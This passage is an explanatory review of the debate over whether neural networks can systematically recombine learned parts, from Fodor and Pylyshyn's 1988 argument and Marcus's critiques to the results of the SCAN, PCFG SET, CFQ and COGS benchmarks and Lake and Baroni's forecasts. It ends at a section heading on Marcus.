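# Forecasts that neural networks cannot recombine what they have learned, and how they fared

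## What systematicity means and what Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed

A neural network is a computer model made of many simple connected units. It learns a task from examples by adjusting the strengths of the connections. A person who learns a new verb can use it at once in a question, in the past tense or after "don't". Researchers have long disagreed about whether a network that has mastered thousands of sentences can recombine what it has learned in the same way. In 2017 and 2018 networks failed tests of this ability on SCAN, a small artificial language of commands, and many researchers took the failures as evidence of a lasting limit. Their interpretation drew on a much older argument by the philosopher Fodor and the psychologist Pylyshyn. Their 1988 paper, *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that networks could not explain how the mind works, because human thought always has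 a property, systematicity, that a network may easily lack.

### Systematicity, productivity and compositional generalisation

Systematicity means that anyone who can understand or produce one combination of parts can also handle related combinations of the same parts. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, give the example "Ann introduced Bill to Claire". Anyone who understands that sentence also understands "Bill introduced Claire to Ann" and the other orderings of the three names. Systematicity applies to grammar but not to vocabulary, because each word must be learned separately. A person can know the word "cat" without knowing what "deciduous conifer" refers to.

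Productivity is the ability to handle combinations that are longer or more deeply nested than any encountered before. Anyone who can follow "the cat that ate the rat that lived in the house that Jack built" can also follow a longer version that begins "the dog that chased the cat".

Researchers measure compositional generalisation, which is correct behaviour on new combinations of familiar parts. Suppose a learner knows that "walk" calls for one step and "walk twice" for two, and then learns that "dax" calls for a hop. A learner who generalises compositionally will hop two times on hearing "dax twice", even if it has never met the two words together. The term describes the learner's behaviour, regardless of the internal process that produces it.

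To measure compositional generalisation, researchers divide their examples into a training set, from which the network learns, and a test set, which they hold back. A random division would make the test items closely resemble the training items, so they deliberately keep certain combinations out of the training set. Many of the networks in these experiments are sequence-to-sequence models, which read one string of symbols and write another. For example, a model might read "dax twice" and write the symbol for a hop two times. A small model of this kind usually starts from random connection strengths and learns only the task. Large language models first go through pretraining, which is training on a large, general body of text or code, mostly to predict the next word.

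### The argument of 1988

Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote against connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind by means of neural networks, which was then winning over psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists. They defended what they called the Classical view, on which thinking consists of operations on structured symbols, much as in a computer program. Their argument from systematicity runs as follows:

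1. Human abilities come in linked families. Nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John".
2. A symbol system has such families by default.
3. A network does not.
4. So networks do not explain why human abilities come in families.

Fodor and Pylyshyn relied on everyday observation as evidence that abilities come in linked families, and they used a phrase book for comparison. A traveller who memorised an enormous phrase book could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. No native speaker is in that position. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought much the same of animals. If only language users were systematic, it should be common to find an animal that can learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle but cannot learn to choose the reverse. They granted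 that this was an empirical question but said they were "prepared to bet" that such animals are not common. They called a mind with such isolated abilities "punctate" and held that punctate minds do not occur.

Systematicity gave Fodor and Pylyshyn the same conclusion as the argument from productivity, which linguists had used since Noam Chomsky, but from a premise that is harder to deny. The productivity argument assumes that human capacity is unlimited in principle, and leading connectionists did not accept this. David Rumelhart and James McClelland pointed out how badly people cope with sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved".

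A symbol system gets its families of abilities from the way it builds sentences. Suppose a grammar has one rule, that a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase make a sentence, and lists "John" and "the girl" as noun phrases and "loves" as a verb. The rule yields four sentences, and anyone who has the grammar has all four. Symbol systems are systematic only by default, because a designer can rig one to be punctate, for instance by allowing "Ann" only as the first noun phrase. As Goodale and Mascarenhas note, the rigged system is more complicated than the plain one, and the designer would have to justify the complication.

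In the networks that Fodor and Pylyshyn considered, a unit or group of units represents a whole thought, and that representation has no parts that the network could use elsewhere. A network with a unit for "John loves the girl" may or may not have one for "the girl loves John". A modeller can build a network that infers P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q" as easily as one that makes both inferences. They concluded that, on connectionist principles, gaps in ability should "proliferate arbitrarily", so the orderliness of actual minds needs explaining.

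Fodor and Pylyshyn foresaw that a connectionist might answer by building only networks that have both units. They replied that stipulating that all minds are systematic does not explain why they are. They argued that a theory must also supply a mechanism that makes minds systematic, and that the only mechanism known to do this was the Classical one.

*From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual form of the dilemma this leaves for connectionists. A network without symbolic structure will fail to match human behaviour. If a network does match it, the network merely implements a symbol system, and psychologists can learn something from it about the underlying machinery but nothing new about thought. Fodor and Pylyshyn did not object to using networks to study that machinery, and remarked that people who model rocks at the level of molecules do not claim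 to have a new theory of geology that does away with mountains.

### A forecast about behaviour and a claim about explanation

The dilemma contains two claims that later debate often merges. The first is a behavioural forecast that trained networks will not generalise systematically, which an experiment can refute. The second is an explanatory claim that even a network that does generalise systematically would not explain why minds always do, and a test score alone cannot refute this.

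Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate the difference with a language of four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb, where a and b are names and R is a relation such as "sees". The simplest way to handle this language is a lookup table with one row for each sentence. A mind with this table understands all four sentences, so its behaviour is perfectly systematic. But deleting the row for bRa leaves an equally valid table, so nothing about tables explains why every speaker should understand all four. A grammar with two names, one relation and a rule for joining them does explain it, because excluding only bRa would require an extra rule.

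Behaviour can still help to distinguish a table of memorised sentences from a grammar. The philosopher Gareth Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences. One speaker might have learned 100 separate facts, while another might have learned twenty words and a way of combining them. Evans proposed, as Russin and colleagues recount it, introducing a new name, z, in the sentence Fz and seeing whether the speaker then understands Gz and Hz, where G and H are predicates the speaker already knows. A speaker with only a table would have no entry for those sentences. Present-day tests on neural networks are nearly the same. Passing one is therefore some evidence about the network's mechanism, though it does not show why the network acquired that mechanism or whether every such network would.

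Scholars disagree about which claim mattered in 1988. Goodale and Mascarenhas hold that it was the explanatory one, since Fodor and Pylyshyn recommended networks as a way to implement symbol systems and so must accept that networks can behave systematically. Russin and colleagues think the argument also made a forecast with "real predictive upshot". The original text gives some support to both readings, but its forecast applies only to networks whose representations have no parts. A network that passed a test might have developed such parts during training, in which case its success would leave the 1988 argument largely unaffected.

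### Marcus's argument about the training space

Ten years later, *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (Marcus, 1998) turned the behavioural side into an exact claim about learning. Marcus, also a psychologist, described each input to a network as a list of features that each take one of two values, such as 0 or 1. The training space contains every input made up entirely of feature values that occurred in training, including inputs the network never saw. Marcus argued that the standard networks of the time could not extend a rule beyond that space if the rule applies to everything in a class and gives each input its own output. Copying the input and adding "-ed" to a verb are both such rules.

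Marcus's main example is the identity function, f(x) = x. A small version appears in *Relations between Variables* (Marcus, 2003), a chapter of his book *The Algebraic Mind*, first published in 2001. The learner sees four strings, 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000, each paired with itself, and must then say what goes with 1111. People answer 1111, but the network generally answers 1110. Every training string ended in 0, so a final 1 lies outside the training space.

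Marcus's 1998 experiments used strings of ten binary digits. When he trained a network on all 1,024 strings, it mastered the task. When he trained it only on the even numbers, it failed on the odd ones, even when he varied the learning rate, the order of the examples, and the number of units and layers between input and output. The probability of a final 1 was zero in the training data, and the network extended that pattern. Marcus considered this a legitimate inference, though not the one humans make.

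The cause lies in back-propagation, the usual method for training networks, which compares the network's output with the correct one and adjusts each connection to reduce the error. For a connection from unit a to output unit j, the adjustment is:

change in weight = learning rate × (target of j − output of j) × output of j × (1 − output of j) × activation of a

If unit a is off throughout training, the last factor is zero and the connection never changes. No other output unit appears in the formula, so what the network learns about copying the first nine digits does not carry over to the tenth. The output units share hidden units, but Marcus argued that this is not enough for the network to extend the rule to the tenth digit.

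Marcus found the same failure with words. He trained a simple recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a trace of what came before, to complete "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip". Given "a blicket is a", it did not produce "blicket". It still failed after he trained it on sentences such as "the bee sniffs the blicket", which made the word familiar and left only its place in the pattern new. He predicted that more examples of the same kind would not help either: a network could learn "an X is an X" for 999 words and would still fail on the thousandth. His evidence suggests that humans need far fewer examples. After he and his colleagues played seven-month-old infants two minutes of nonsense sentences on a pattern such as "ga na ga", the infants paid attention for longer when sentences made of entirely new syllables broke the pattern.

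Jeffrey Elman, who had designed the recurrent network, replied with a case in which it did generalise. Marcus answered that the case lay inside the training space and did not involve a rule that gives each input its own output.

Marcus made the claim firmly but limited it to networks that spread each variable over several units and learn by back-propagation or a similarly local method. He showed that a network that represents a whole number by the activity of a single unit can copy any number, but he regarded such a network as an implementation of an algebraic rule. He left open how well standard networks generalise within the training space. He also considered whether a richer encoding, in which new words share their features with old ones, might bring all new items inside that space. He rejected this as a general solution because realistic new items would often contain untrained features.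 How often they do depends on the encoding and the amount of training, and he gave no figure for it in his argument.

### Networks with constituent structure

Fodor and Pylyshyn had written that no serious proposals existed for giving networks constituent structure, that is, representations with reusable parts. The computer scientist Paul Smolensky offered one. Smolensky, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, described the tensor product representation, a method for tying a filler, such as John, to a role, such as agent. Each is a list of numbers, and the network multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. In a worked case from Marcus, John is 110 and agent is 011, and the product is a grid:

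| | 0 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **1** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the grid for John as agent to the grid for the girl as the one he loves gives a pattern for "John loves the girl". Swapping John and the girl gives a pattern for "the girl loves John", built from the same lists. Smolensky concluded that Fodor and Pylyshyn were wrong to say that networks lack constituent structure.

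Fodor (1997) still maintained, in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, that Smolensky's solution did not work. Marcus observed that a tensor product only ties fillers to roles, and that a network needs further mechanisms to apply a rule to them. According to Goodale and Mascarenhas, Smolensky accepted that making a network systematic takes considerable ingenuity, whereas symbol systems are systematic almost automatically.

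The philosopher David Chalmers found a different fault. All sides agree that a network can implement a symbol system. But Fodor and Pylyshyn derived unsystematic behaviour from basic features of networks, and a network that implements a symbol system has those features too. As Russin and colleagues report the objection, the argument would prove that even a symbol system loses its systematicity when it runs on a network, which is absurd. The objection seriously weakens any forecast based only on the fact that a system is a network, but it does less to meet the demand for an explanation of systematicity.

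The designer supplies the roles and fillers in Smolensky's scheme, but most networks in use today start without them. Transformers, the design behind current large language models, have no built-in sensitivity to constituent structure. Russin and colleagues judge that transformers largely retain the features that troubled Fodor and Pylyshyn. If an ordinary transformer generalises systematically, it must have learned to do so in training.

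## The SCAN experiments and the benchmarks that followed, 2017–2020

By 2017 recurrent networks were the best machine translation systems, even though most of the sentences they translated were not in their training data. But they needed far more data than people do, which suggested that they did not recombine words by rule. To study this, Lake and Baroni (2018), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built an artificial language small enough that they could control exactly which combinations appeared in training. They called it SCAN because it simplifies the earlier CommAI Navigation tasks.

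### A language of 20,910 commands

A SCAN command is a phrase in simplified English, and the correct response is a sequence of actions. The language has 13 words: the verbs "walk", "look", "run", "jump" and "turn", the directions "left" and "right", and the words "opposite", "around", "twice", "thrice", "and" and "after". There are six actions: WALK, LOOK, RUN, JUMP, LTURN (turn left) and RTURN (turn right). A few rules fix the meaning of every command:

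| Phrase | Actions |
|---|---|
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
| jump opposite left | LTURN LTURN JUMP |
| jump around left | LTURN JUMP, four times over |
| x twice | the actions for x, two times over |
| x thrice | the actions for x, three times over |
| x and y | the actions for x, then those for y |
| x after y | the actions for y, then those for x |

In the command "jump around left after jump twice", the word "after" means that the second phrase is carried out first. "Jump twice" gives JUMP JUMP, and "jump around left" gives LTURN JUMP four times, so the full answer is JUMP JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP. A learner who has worked out the rules from other verbs needs to know only that "jump" means JUMP.

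The rules allow 20,910 commands. Four of the five verbs can stand alone, and all five can take "left" or "right", either directly or after "opposite" or "around". This makes 34 phrases, or 102 once "twice" and "thrice" are included. A command is either one of these phrases or two of them joined by "and" or "after", so the total is 102 + 2 × 102 × 102. The grammar has no recursion: no phrase can contain another of its own kind. This limits the longest command to nine words and the longest answer to 48 actions, which restricts how far SCAN can test productivity.

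Lake and Baroni trained sequence-to-sequence models made of two recurrent networks. One, the encoder, reads the command word by word and produces a list of numbers, called a state, that represents the whole command. The other, the decoder, starts from that state and writes one action at a time until it writes a stop symbol. Some of the models used the simple recurrent network that Marcus had tested in the 1990s. Others used newer designs, the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit), whose gates control how much information passes from one step to the next.

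They tried each design with and without attention, a mechanism that lets the decoder use the encoder's state at every word instead of only the last. They also varied the number of layers (one or two), the units per layer (from 25 to 400) and the amount of dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training to discourage memorisation. They trained nearly all of the 180 resulting versions five times from different random starting points, with 100,000 presentations of commands each time. For each test they reported results for the version that did best on that test and for the version that did best overall, an LSTM with two layers of 200 units and no attention.

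### Random and longer commands

When Lake and Baroni trained the networks on a random 80% of the commands and tested them on the rest, the best network answered 99.8% correctly. The version that performed best overall did well even with much less variety in training, scoring 93% after training on 4% of the commands. It scored 54% after training on 2% and about 5% after training on 1% (roughly 210 commands).

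These are real generalisations, but they require little recombination. In the run with 2% of the commands, every phrase without "and" or "after" that appeared in the test had also appeared in training, eight times on average, so the network mostly had to join two familiar halves. The simple recurrent networks without attention scored below 1.5%, but they did just as badly on the training commands, so their low test scores do not show whether they could generalise.

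The length split is harder. Its training set has all 16,990 commands that take at most 22 actions, and its test set has the remaining 3,920, which take 24 to 48. One test command is "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice", which takes 25 actions. All its words and both of its phrases appear in the training set. The best network on this split, a GRU with attention and only 50 units, scored 20.8%, and the network that was best overall scored 13.8%.

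Nearly all the successes of the overall-best version were on the shortest answers in the test, and its accuracy fell sharply between 25 and 26 actions. It also succeeded only on commands of eight or nine words, the length of every training command whose answer had 20 or more actions. The four-word command "jump around left thrice" needs 24 actions, but it looks nothing like those training commands.

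Lake and Baroni checked two simpler explanations. The first was that the decoder, by picking one action at a time, missed correct answers that the network assigned a higher probability as a whole. But in almost every error, the network assigned its wrong answer a higher probability than the correct one. The second was that the decoder stopped too soon, so they prevented it from stopping before the correct length. The overall-best version's accuracy then rose only to 23.6%, but the small GRU's rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, so early stopping accounts for about half of the GRU's errors. Even with this help, the GRU's accuracy fell from about 96% on answers of 24 actions to 23% on answers of 48.

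### "Turn left" and "jump"

The experiment closest to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument presented one verb only in isolation during training. In the add-jump split, the training set contains "jump" on its own and all the commands without it, such as "run twice" and "walk opposite left and run twice". The test set contains all the longer commands with "jump". To make sure the networks learned the word, Lake and Baroni devoted about a tenth of training presentations to it. They also ran the experiment with "turn left" in place of "jump".

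The best network for "turn left" scored 90.3%, while the best for "jump" scored 1.2%. The version that did best overall scored 90.0% on "turn left" and 0.08% on "jump".

Lake and Baroni explained the difference by where the two actions occur in training. Even when "turn left" appears only as a standalone command, LTURN occurs in many other answers. For example, the answer to "walk left and jump left" is LTURN WALK LTURN JUMP. In the add-jump split, JUMP occurs only as the answer to a single one-word command, and the networks could not combine it with other actions. The case resembles Marcus's experiment with binary strings that all ended in 0.

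The encoder's internal states fit this explanation. Lake and Baroni compared the states for different commands using the cosine, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The training commands closest to "run" were "look" (0.73) and "walk" (0.65). The closest to "jump" were "run" (0.15), "walk" (0.13) and "turn right" (0.12), so the network had hardly linked "jump" to the other verbs. "Run twice" was close to "look twice" (0.72), but the nearest neighbour of "jump twice" was "walk and walk", at only 0.19.

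In the random split, where the network saw "jump" in ordinary combinations during training, the neighbours of "jump" resembled those of "run". Lake and Baroni concluded that the network did not apply "twice" or "around" to "jump" because it had not learned that "jump" is like the other verbs. A system with a rule for "twice" that applied to any verb would not need to learn that similarity. Lake and Baroni did not move "jump" closer to "run" to see whether the network would then succeed, so the comparison shows only that isolation and failure occurred together.

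Accuracy rose gradually as more combinations were added to the training set. With 8 different composed "jump" commands in training, the best network for this task answered 38.3% of the other "jump" commands correctly. With 16 it reached 77.8%, and with 32, 88.4%. A few dozen examples are not many in a language of this size, and Lake and Baroni called the network's ability to generalise impressive. But they expected a learner that had found the rule to apply it everywhere at once, and the gradual improvement did not suggest that the network had done so.

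The successful "turn left" networks also made strange errors. Lake and Baroni studied a typical run of the overall-best version, which made 45 mistakes, all on commands that joined two phrases. One of the phrases was plain "turn left" in 22 cases and "turn left thrice" in the other 23. The network carried out "jump right and turn left twice" and "turn left thrice and turn left", but it failed on "jump right and turn left", although it could carry out "turn left" by itself.

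If the network had understood the rules and only slipped occasionally, its mistakes should have been scattered or fallen on the longest commands. A person who understood the longer of these commands would almost certainly understand the shorter. Lake and Baroni therefore took the errors as a sign that the network had reached 90% accuracy without learning the rules. In the "jump" experiment, a typical run got only two composed commands right, "jump and run opposite right" and "jump and walk around left thrice". Both begin with a single JUMP, the only way the network had ever used the action.

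To see whether the problem went beyond SCAN, Lake and Baroni trained a network on 10,000 short English sentences with French translations and added 1,000 copies of "I am daxy", translated as "je suis daxiste". They then tested the invented adjective in eight other sentences, such as "you are daxy", "he is not daxy" and "I am very daxy". The training data contained these patterns with 22 other predicates on average. The network translated only "he is daxy" correctly. It made no mistakes on the same eight patterns with "tired", which had occurred in 80 different constructions. The test shows that this kind of failure can happen in translation, but one invented word and eight sentences are too few to measure how often translation systems fail.

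The training data in these experiments contained enough examples to work out every rule, but did not establish that the rules apply to "jump". Baroni later granted, in *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019), that a learner that has met a word only in isolation could reasonably conclude that it belongs to a different class from "run". English has such words, such as "ouch", which nobody combines with "twice" to give an instruction. Lake and Baroni suspected that people would have no trouble with the task, but did not test any people. Critics later raised further doubts about the length split and the add-jump split.

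### New combinations of well-known words

The original team raised the first of these doubts. In *Rearranging the Familiar*, Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018) conceded that the "jump" test arguably measures how quickly a network learns a new word more than how well it combines words. They devised new splits of SCAN in which every word occurs many times in training and only certain combinations are missing. All the splits rely on the symmetry between "left" and "right". For example, a network trained on "walk left", "walk right" and "walk around left" has enough information to work out "walk around right".

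They used the LSTM that did best overall in the earlier experiments and again trained it five times on each split. "Any verb" in the table means "walk", "look", "run" or "jump". They left out the matching "turn" commands, which follow a slightly different pattern and lowered the scores.

| Combination missing from training | Accuracy on commands that contain it |
|---|---|
| "jump around right" | 98.43% |
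| any verb + "right" | 23.49% |
| any verb + "opposite right" | 47.62% |
| any verb + "around right" | 2.46% |

The network could apply "around right" to a fourth verb after learning it with three others, but it could hardly ever build "around right" from its parts. Length alone cannot be the reason. In the test where the network scored 23.49%, the missing phrases were among the shortest in the language, and it had been trained on longer ones such as "run opposite right". Length may still matter, since "opposite right" needs two turns and "around right" needs four, and Loula and colleagues suggested that memory contributes to the gap between the scores for those two phrases. The score for "opposite right" also varied greatly from run to run, with a standard deviation of almost 18 points.

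They then measured how many examples of "around right" the network needed. When they added all of the about 1,100 commands with "look around right" to the training data, it scored almost perfectly on "jump around right". With only 64 of these commands it scored about 70%, and its score peaked with 512. One verb was therefore enough, but the network needed hundreds of examples with that verb. They took this as evidence that it was accumulating support for a particular phrase rather than inferring a rule.

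Its mistakes were again odd. It could carry out "jump right after walk around right", but when given "walk around right" alone, it went left on one of the four turns.

These splits answer the objection that the network had not properly learned the word. A smaller ambiguity remains in the "around right" split, where "around" occurs in training only with "left", so a learner could in principle treat "around left" as a fixed expression. But "right" and "left" behave alike everywhere else, so the training data support the intended rule fairly strongly.

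The scores also depended on the design of the network. Baroni reports that by 2019 more careful tuning had raised recurrent networks to 12.5% on the add-jump split. A convolutional network, which combines neighbouring words layer by layer instead of processing them in order, reached 69.2% on add-jump and 56.7% on "around right". Baroni and his colleague Roberto Dessì had expected the convolutional network to learn some of the rules and miss others, for example "twice" but not "thrice". Its mistakes were instead spread across all the constructions, so that it could carry out "jump left after walk" but not "jump left after run". A score well above zero therefore did not prove that a network had learned even part of the grammar.

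### Five tests in place of one

SCAN reuses the same few phrases, and its splits test several abilities at once. In *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues thought that researchers disagreed about whether networks are compositional partly because they meant different things by the word. They separated five meanings and wrote a test for each. Their artificial language, PCFG SET, consists of instructions for editing strings of symbols. "Repeat A B C" gives A B C A B C. "Echo remove_first D K , E F" first removes the string before the comma and then repeats the last symbol of the rest, which gives E F F. Unlike SCAN, the language is recursive, so instructions can be nested to any depth. Hupkes and colleagues matched the lengths and depths of the instructions to those of sentences in a large collection of English text.

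They trained an LSTM with attention, a convolutional network and a transformer on about 85,000 examples and obtained these scores, in per cent:

| Test | LSTM | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 79 | 85 | 92 |
| Unseen pairs of functions | 53 | 56 | 72 |
| More functions than in training | 30 | 31 | 50 |
| Same answer for a synonym, equally common | 80 | 95 | 98 |
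| Same answer for a synonym, met only in simple instructions | 60 | 58 | 90 |
| Same answer when worked out step by step | 46 | 59 | 54 |
| Rule applied to exceptions, at its peak | 68 | 79 | 88 |

The test of systematicity withheld four pairs of functions from training, such as "swap" directly followed by "repeat", but kept each function in the training set in other combinations. All three networks did markedly worse on these pairs than on the ordinary test, but scored well above the near-zero results on the add-jump split. The test of productivity trained the networks on instructions with up to eight functions and tested them on instructions with at least nine. Stopping too early did not explain most of these failures, since only 22% of the LSTM's wrong answers, and fewer than 10% of the other networks', appeared intact within the correct answer.

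One of the synonym tests resembles the "jump" experiment. Hupkes and colleagues gave a function a second name, which appeared in training only in instructions with no other function. They then tested whether the network gave the same answer under either name in longer instructions. The transformer did so 90% of the time, but much of this consistency came from getting both answers right. When at least one answer was wrong, the two matched only 34% of the time, so the transformer did not fully treat the names as equivalent.

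The step-by-step test gives the best clue to how the networks worked. Hupkes and colleagues made each network solve the innermost part of an instruction, put its answer back into the instruction, and continue outwards. A network that works from the inside out should reach the same final answer either way, but for all three networks the answers often differed. A network might solve "reverse echo A B C D E" but fail on "reverse A B C D E E", although the second is the first with one step completed. No function in training had applied directly to a string of more than five symbols. The LSTM's accuracy dropped to zero at six symbols, and the other two networks managed only slightly longer strings. The researchers suggested that the networks had learned to apply several functions at once and had not formed a general version of each.

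In the last test, by contrast, the networks showed some preference for rules over memorising each case. When the training data included a few exceptions to a rule, the networks at first applied the rule to most of them, much as children say "goed" for "went". Hupkes and colleagues did not search for the best settings for each design, and they warned against drawing general conclusions about LSTMs, convolutional networks or transformers from the scores.

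### CFQ: measuring how new a combination is

Researchers had so far chosen by hand which combinations to withhold from training. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019), Keysers, Schärli and colleagues at Google set out to calculate which ones to withhold. They called the rules that generate an example its atoms, and the ways it combines those rules its compounds. Suppose a network trains on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" A fair test is "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?", which has the same atoms in a new compound. An ideal split keeps each atom equally common in the training and test sets while making the compounds as different as possible.

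To measure the difference between two distributions, they used the Chernoff coefficient. If an item k has frequency pₖ in training and qₖ in the test, then

C = Σₖ pₖ^α × qₖ^(1−α)

and the divergence is 1 − C. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. For atoms they set α to 0.5, which treats training and test alike. For compounds they set it to 0.1, because what matters most is whether a compound occurs in training at all. Take a compound that makes up half of the test but only 1% of training. With α at 0.5 it adds 0.07 to C, and with α at 0.1 it adds 0.34. If the compound were absent from training, it would add nothing in either case. The lower setting thus gives a network's brief acquaintance with a compound much more weight.

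An algorithm then built the split by adding examples one at a time to the training or the test set, keeping the atom divergence at or below 0.02 and making the compound divergence as high as possible. Keysers and colleagues called the result a maximum compound divergence (MCD) split. They used this method on a new dataset, Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), which has 239,357 English questions, mostly about films and the people who make them. The network must turn each question into a query for Freebase, a public database of facts. Generating CFQ took 443 rules, compared with 38 for SCAN.

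They trained an LSTM with attention, a transformer, and a Universal Transformer, a variant that applies the same layer repeatedly. Each network had about 96,000 training questions from CFQ or about 8,000 training commands from SCAN. The scores are averages in per cent:

| Network | CFQ, random | CFQ, MCD | SCAN, random | SCAN, MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4 | 14.9 | 99.9 | 6.1 |
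| Transformer | 98.5 | 17.9 | 100.0 | 1.1 |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0 | 18.9 | 99.9 | 1.2 |

Keysers and colleagues also made splits with intermediate divergences and found that accuracy fell steadily as the compounds became less familiar. On CFQ, compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy between splits, while the difference in length between training and test examples accounted for only 11% to 22%. The gains from adding more data of the same kind had largely levelled off by about 80,000 questions.

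The most common error was to leave out part of the question. For "Which female Spanish film producer was M3's spouse?", where M3 stands for a name, the best network left out "female". All three networks failed in every run on "Did a male film director edit and direct M0 and M1?" Training had included 1,432 questions of this form with two verbs and 909 with two objects, but none with both. In one answer, the query covered directing for both films but editing only for M0.

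Keysers and colleagues also applied their method to the original SCAN splits. They found an atom divergence of 0.08 in the add-jump split, well above their limit, so the split changes how common the words are as well as how they combine. The "turn left" split had a slightly lower divergence, and its training set covers 94% of the commands, compared with 63% for "jump". The amount and mix of training data may therefore explain some of the gap in accuracy between "turn left" (90.3%) and "jump" (1.2%). On the length split, both kinds of transformer scored 0% and the LSTM about 14%, so switching to a transformer did not by itself solve the problem.

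### COGS: new words and new structures

CFQ measures novelty precisely, but its test set does not isolate any particular rule of English. *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) withheld from training combinations that linguists would recognise. A network reads an English sentence and writes its meaning as a logical formula. "A cat smiled" becomes cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁), which means that x₁ is a cat and is the one smiling in the event x₂. The training set has 24,155 examples, and the generalisation test has 1,000 sentences for each of 21 kinds of withheld combination.

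Eighteen of the gaps are lexical, meaning that a familiar word appears in a familiar structure where it did not occur in training. For example, "hedgehog" appears once in training, as the subject of a sentence, and the network must then interpret "The baby liked the hedgehog". In another case, "blessed" appears in an active sentence, and the network must then interpret "A muffin was blessed". *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes such cases as filling fixed templates. The other three gaps are structural. In one, phrases such as "the cake on the plate" appear in training only as objects, and the network must interpret "The cake on the table burned". In the other two, it must handle clauses or phrases nested 3 to 12 levels deep after training on at most 2.

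Kim and Linzen trained a transformer and two LSTMs, one that read each sentence forwards and one that read it in both directions. Each had about 10 million adjustable parameters and no pretraining. All scored 96% to 99% on new sentences of the kinds they had trained on. On the withheld combinations, the transformer scored 35%, the forward LSTM 32% and the two-way LSTM 16%. These scores varied widely between runs that differed only in their random starting points.

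The average combines very different scores. The transformer scored 99% on turning active verbs into passives and 87% on using a common noun as a subject after training on it as an object, but every network scored between 0% and 2% on the three structural gaps. Most of the lost marks still came from lexical failures, since a network that solved all the lexical gaps and none of the structural ones would have scored 86%.

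When Kim and Linzen gave the networks 100 examples of each withheld word instead of one, accuracy rose to 63% for the transformer, 54% for the forward LSTM and 50% for the two-way LSTM. All of the improvement was on lexical gaps. A larger network did not help, as a transformer with nearly five times as many parameters averaged 20%, with even more variation between runs.

In 90.3% of the errors on nested sentences, the network's answer ended too soon. The networks failed even on sentences nested 3 to 5 levels deep, which people can understand. The comparison with people is less certain for modifiers such as "on the table". In a collection of speech addressed to children, Kim and Linzen found such phrases attached to the subject only 13 times and to the object more than 100 times. Children therefore hear a few examples, and nobody had tested whether people would make the generalisation from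 none.

The scoring also counted errors of form. For "Paula packed", the transformer's formula was marked wrong because it lacked the final bracket, though it was otherwise correct, and 12% of the transformer's errors were similarly malformed. *ReCOGS* (2023) showed that incidental details of how COGS writes its formulas strongly affect the scores, including those on the structural gaps.

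## What researchers predicted from the failures

The networks in the SCAN experiments were small and had trained only on the task, so using their failures to predict how other networks would behave, or what would fix the problem, meant going beyond the evidence. Researchers made such predictions between 2017 and 2022, not all of them cautiously. Lake and Baroni, who had published the best-known failures, were among the more cautious.

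### What Lake and Baroni expected

Lake and Baroni made four forecasts. The first came from their translation experiment, in which the network mostly failed to reuse the invented adjective "daxy" after training on 1,000 copies of "I am daxy". To check whether the repetition caused the failure, they tried fewer copies. With 100 the result was the same, and with 1 or 10 the network got nothing right. They predicted that models "will similarly struggle with systematic compositionality in larger data sets" when they have to take in a new word, but in the same sentence they called the translation problem "small-scale" and the result "preliminary". They did not say how large a data set they had in mind, and the forecast does not mention larger networks.

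The second forecast was a diagnosis. They believed that current models lacked "the ability to extract systematic rules from the training data". One such rule is

translate(x twice) = translate(x) translate(x)

where x is a variable that can stand for any command, including a new one. Lake and Baroni conceded that their results could look like "a trivial confirmation" of a basic principle of machine learning, that training and test data should come from the same distribution. They answered that in terms of rules the two sets of commands are "quite similar", and that people do generalise to new cases when they know the rule. The diagnosis is hard to test by score alone, because a network that passes may have acquired the missing ability.

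Lake and Baroni's third forecast was that certain shortcuts might solve SCAN but were "unlikely to help with more general" sequence-to-sequence problems. They were in effect warning that a high score on SCAN might mean little. For example, a designer can give a network a copying mechanism, which carries symbols straight from the input to the output, or can choose a special starting point for a new word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word.

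The fourth forecast was that learning to learn might fix these failures. A network would practise in many learning environments with similar rules and be rewarded for success in new ones. This "might encourage learners to discover the shared general rules", and it would not require changing the network itself. The researchers also suggested giving the network separate functions for words such as "twice", which it would learn to combine, and a memory for storing variables. They wrote that it remained to be seen whether any of these would be "a truly general solution".

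Lake and Baroni hoped for systematic neural networks and expected them to improve machine translation and language modelling. They did not predict that neural networks would never be systematic. They also thought that existing networks' lack of systematicity was "likely contributing" to their need for very large training sets.

### Marcus on hierarchy and the training space

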